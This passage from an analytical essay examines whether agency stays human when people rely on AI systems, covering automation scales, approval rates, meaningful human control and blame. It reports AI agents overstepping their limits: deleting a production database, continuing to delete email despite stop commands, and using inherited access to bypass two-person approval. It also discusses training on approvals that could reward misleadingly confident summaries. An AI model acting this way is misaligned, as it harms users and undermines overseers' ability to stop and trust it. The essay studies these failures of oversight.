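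A company that replaces its chatbot's model, perhaps only to make it faster or cheaper, could change every user's advice at once. The two models in the Korean experiment answered the same question very differently, and this led to a difference of 13.7 percentage points in participants' holdings of high-risk products. If a million savers with €10,000 each saw GPT-4o's portfolio instead of GPT-4 Turbo's, and responded as the participants did, they would hold about €1.4 billion less in high-risk products.

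There is little field evidence for joint effects of this kind. Choi and colleagues used a hypothetical balance, Sharma and colleagues had only transcripts, and Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a theorem. The field studies of automated investment advice that Choi and colleagues cite found changes in individual investors' behaviour, such as more frequent trading or better diversification, which do not show that a market moved. Calder-Wang and Kim's study of rents comes closest to measuring a joint effect, but it concerns specialised software that many landlords used to price the same kind of product.

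When a chatbot's model changes, researchers could test whether its financial advice affects what users do with their money. They could put the same financial questions to the old and new versions, work out how the advice had shifted, and check whether users then moved their money in that direction more than similar people who don't use the chatbot. They would need account records as well as chat logs, and few organisations have both.

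Any joint movement among chatbot users would also need to be compared with that among clients of human advisers. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research that found financial advisers do little to tailor portfolios to their clients. These clients may therefore move together too, although thousands of separate advisers are unlikely to change their minds on the same day.

### A joint effect without a joint aim

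The €300 million could flow into equities without anyone intending it, because each saver wants a better pension and the chatbot answers one question at a time. The causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents can check whether the advice is aimed at moving prices or only has that effect. Suppose the savers' purchases began to push prices down instead of up. If the chatbot would still give the same advice, then the advice wasn't aimed at moving prices.

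The whole arrangement could count as an agent only if information about the results reached later answers. This could happen if the chatbot looked up current prices, users reported how their investments had done, or the company trained its next model on their conversations.

But feedback alone wouldn't be enough. Imagine a chatbot that looks up prices and recommends whichever shares have risen most in the past month. Its users buy them, the price rises further, and the chatbot recommends the same shares again. This loop could inflate a bubble, but it has no aim. If buying stopped raising the price, the chatbot would recommend other shares.

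A system that aimed at a higher price would instead change its advice in whatever way kept the price rising, and this would be evidence of a joint aim. If a new rule halved the amount that each user could invest, the system might recommend the shares to twice as many people. If buying no longer raised the price, it might advise current owners not to sell. A company could build such a system deliberately, for instance to support the price of its own shares. Individual users would have trouble noticing because each would see only one ordinary recommendation.

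Training on users' ratings might produce something similar by accident. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the users' beliefs, judgements or actions. If a company rewarded its models for thumbs-ups, later versions might take over more of their users' decisions.

The researchers tested one step of this process with a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this behaviour. Choosing from more answers changed the rate of the behaviour only slightly, so in this test the preference model did little to discourage or encourage it.

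Kenton and colleagues count a trained system together with its training process, so a chatbot that a company keeps retraining on user ratings could qualify as part of an agent that seeks approval. If users came to prefer answers that left decisions to them, later models would give more of those answers. If users gave better ratings after making money, such an agent could also come to seek higher share prices, because training would favour advice that made prices rise, including by getting many people to buy at once. Ratings that users give during a conversation come too early to have this effect, because nobody yet knows how the investment will turn out.

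## Tests of whether the agency is still human, applied to the cases

A million savers who follow one chatbot's advice still set their own goals and place their own orders, even if their combined purchases have an effect that none of them wanted. Whether the agency in such an arrangement is still human depends on which of the operator's eight roles people still fill, and on what difference they make in those roles.

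### Who holds which role

In the table, "shared" means that people and software each do a substantial part, and "unknown" means that the answer can't be determined from published accounts. Payne's war games are not included because no person took part after a game began.

| Case | Goal | Question | Choice | Check | Action | Report | Memory | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HustleGPT | Human | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human | Shared | Human |
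| Romantic messages written by Claude | Human | Human | Automated | Unknown | Human | Human | Shared | Human |
| GPT-5 at Red Queen Bio | Human | Human | Shared | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Human | Shared | Automated | Shared | Shared | Automated | Automated | Human |
| Andon Market | Human | Shared | Automated | Shared | Shared | Unknown | Automated | Human |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Human | Shared | Shared | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated | Human |
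| RealPage's AIRM | Human | Automated | Shared | Shared | Shared | Automated | Automated | Human |
| OQ's loan application | Human | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Automated | Human |

In all eight cases, people set the goal and can stop the process, but we don't know that a person did all the choosing in any of them.

Each row describes an arrangement at one point in time, but some of the arrangements changed. Fall handed over the choice of business while he was still doing all the work, and Auto-GPT then took over the reporting and record-keeping. The order was the same in the laboratories, where GPT-5 was already designing the experiments when scientists did everything by hand, and robots and code came later. In these cases the operators handed over the choices first because they wanted to see what the model would choose. Claude Code is an exception, since it carried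 out its own commands from the start and the step-by-step check was dropped later.

The goal column has exceptions outside the table. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents took their goal from another agent.

"Human" in the last column means only that somebody has the authority to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving chatbots and more autonomous agents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effects, and 54 of those involved agents working largely on their own. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In 42 incidents, somebody tried to stop the system or hand the task to a person, and failed. A director of alignment at Meta sent repeated stop commands from her phone to an agent that was deleting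 her email. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had deleted more than 200 messages. The counts come from public reports, so they can't show how common such failures are.

### Two scales of automation

Automation researchers have often reduced rows like these to a single grade each. The best-known scale, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it.

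An oracle can't score above level 4, because the computer acts at every higher level. Fall would get the same grade as a user who read GPT-4's suggestions and ignored most of them. Parasuraman and his co-authors reduce this problem by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. HustleGPT would then score much higher on deciding than on acting.

Feng and colleagues grade the user's role instead, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Their approver corresponds roughly to level 5 of the older scale, and their observer belongs near the top but keeps an emergency off-switch. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability, so their grades describe how much involvement a product allows or requires. To measure autonomy, they propose that an evaluator run the agent without help,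 then let a standby user become more and more involved until the agent reaches a set success rate.

That procedure shows how much help the agent needs, but an operator may be present without helping. For example, a property manager who presses "Accept Rates" every morning without checking the rents is an approver, just like one who checks each rent.

### Replacing the operator with a script

One way to tell these managers apart is to imagine replacing each with a script that always agrees, and count the outcomes that change. Feng and colleagues argue that if an agent can earn money once its user gives a simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

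Anthropic's test of permission prompts is close to this experiment. A script would have approved every dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of them, and so changed those outcomes. If the automated classifier had screened the commands first, replacing the testers with a script would have changed only six outcomes.

Fall overruled GPT-4 much less often than that, but one of his refusals determined what the business would be. A script would have accepted the lawnmower plan, and there would have been no website, no logo and probably no investors. The number of changed outcomes can therefore be a poor guide to how much the person mattered. The script also replaces only the operator's replies to the system, so it leaves out Fall's decision to publish the experiment, which brought in nearly all the money.

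### What an approval rate hides

Companies can measure approval rates much more easily than changed outcomes, but the rates are misleading. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Errors caught | Good recommendations rejected | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script that always agrees | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Someone who rejects 20 at random | 98% | 1 on average | 19 on average | 49 on average |
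| Someone who rejects 20 of the errors | 98% | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Someone who rejects every error | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The two reviewers in the middle have the same approval rate, and both change 20 outcomes compared with the script, but one catches 20 errors and the other catches one on average and misses all 50 about a third of the time. Even a perfect reviewer approves 95 per cent of recommendations. If the system improved until only five recommendations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent and look more like a rubber stamp than either of the two in the middle.

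Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and landlords reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of recommended rents, but we can't learn much from these rates without knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors to see which ones reviewers catch, and checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that both measures amount to workplace surveillance. Reviewers may also start working to satisfy the measures.

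### Which part would adapt?

Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal definition of an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If an ingredient that used to raise the protein yield at Ginkgo began to lower it, the instruments would record the drop and GPT-5 could leave the ingredient out of its next designs. The robots would dispense whatever the designs specified. If the companies stopped caring about cost and wanted a purer protein, GPT-5 would go on cutting costs until somebody changed its instructions.

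The model therefore does most of the adapting of means, while people adapt the ends. The staff also adapted the means when they improved the stock solutions after GPT-5 noted uneven results. Both the model and the people respond to what happens.

The loan OQ applied for is different. If people with low scores began to repay as reliably as everyone else, a bank that refused all of them would not see the change in its own results. It would probably go on refusing them, whether or not a clerk signed the letters. The arrangement resembles the thermostat, which counts as an agent only together with the people who designed it. By this test the agency is still human, but it belongs to the people who built the score and set the cut-off, and they exercised it long before OQ applied.

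### Reasons and understanding

None of this shows whether the people involved understand what the system does on their behalf. That question has been central to the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments have called for "meaningful human control" without defining it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a detailed account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, since somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about people who supervise systems that work far faster than any human can.

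Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be disposed to respond correctly if the reasons or facts were different. They illustrate a failure of this condition with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

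The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must do both, so if programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders who overestimate it, nobody meets the condition, even though everyone involved may be acting in good faith.

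The Bun port does fairly well on both. When Sumner objected to Claude's workarounds, the reviewing copies began enforcing his objection within hours. He knew the program thoroughly and put his name to the result. He hadn't read all of the million lines, but the condition requires him to understand the system's capabilities and effects, not every step.

OQ's case fails the tracing condition in almost the same way as the weapons example. SCHUFA understood the score but denied making the decisions, while the lenders officially made the decisions without understanding it. The Court of Justice closed this gap by placing responsibility with SCHUFA.

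Tracking is harder to judge here because it depends on whose reasons are relevant. A score that predicts defaults well responds to the bank's wish to avoid losses, but it doesn't respond to OQ's claim that some of her data were wrong unless somebody investigates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different moral views can disagree about whether a system meets the condition. They also don't think control guarantees good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is fully in control in their sense. RealPage's rule that let rents rise above the ceiling but not fall below the floor could likewise serve its designers' reasons perfectly while tenants paid more.

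### Who takes the blame

People often look for the agent by asking who was responsible when something went wrong, but this can lead them to the wrong person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can instead protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

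Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't claim they were blameless, but they acted on wrong information that resulted from the plant's design.

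A programmer could end up in a similar position by approving fifty harmless commands in Claude Code and then one that wipes a customer's database. The log would record the programmer's approval, but not that Anthropic had decided how often to ask, or how rarely its testers had refused a dangerous command so late in a session. The programmer still deserves some of the blame for giving the agent access to the database.

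Fall's followers blamed him when HustleGPT faded away, and in his case the person blamed was the person in control. He chose GPT-4, wrote the prompts and could have ignored any reply. His promise to obey the model doesn't excuse him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result.

An AI system can also use a person's authority without that person making the decision. Wang and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The access let Kiro bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The access had been meant for decisions the engineer would make.

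### Does overseeing a system make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the human share of the work tends to shrink even when nobody decides to reduce it. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than people can read them, so users begin to approve them without looking closely. Because the software does the task, users also get out of practice and lose the knowledge they would need to notice a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this, which she called the irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing system as the system becomes more capable.

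They add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users will reward whatever is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that leave out the difficult parts. Later models would then produce more of these.

Their remedies include having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and dropping productivity targets that discourage careful review. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its plan is already under way. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that these can't fix fatigue or restore lost skills.

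The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lasting damage. In Anthropic's test, refusals became rarer within a single session, and a break might reverse that. Much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from users' own reports and early studies of other tasks, such as writing essays. Claude Code's most experienced users also interrupt it more often than newer users do. That doesn't fit easily with a simple decline, though the experienced users may differ from the newer ones in other ways and be doing harder work.

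An oracle's operator would probably lose some skills and keep others. Scientists who carry out experiments that GPT-5 designs get plenty of practice at the bench but very little at designing experiments. After some years, they would still notice a contaminated sample but might miss a badly chosen experiment.

### The employer's answer

Many employers would do badly on these tests too. A restaurant owner doesn't choose the vegetables or taste every dish, and a script that approved everything the chef proposed might do the owner's job just as well for months. The restaurant is still the owner's project, because the owner decided what it was for and can close it. On this view, someone who sets the goal and can stop the process remains the agent, and the first and last columns of the table matter more than the six between them.

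The debate over weapons offers some support for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an argument that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody present during the attack, if commanders followed proper targeting procedures before launching it. They agree that people can exercise control from a distance and well in advance, but they doubt whether commanders understand the weapons well enough for existing procedures to work.

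The comparison with an employer also assumes an employee like a chef, who knows without being told that the owner doesn't want to poison anyone, can refuse an order, and answers for what happens in the kitchen. The Australian whose AI agent removed someone from a gym's waiting list had set a harmless goal and was free to stop the agent. Those two roles are supposed to make the agency his, but he didn't choose the removal and couldn't reverse it.

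He may still be responsible for it. A drunk driver who loses control of the car is responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a person can be responsible for what an AI agent does without having decided on it. The employer's answer is therefore better evidence of who is responsible than of who chose the means.

How much control a person gets from being able to stop a system depends on whether they would learn of a problem in time and whether stopping would work. Andon Labs could review its shop agent's recommendation to dismiss a worker before anyone acted on it. The company that lost its database in nine seconds had no time for such a review.
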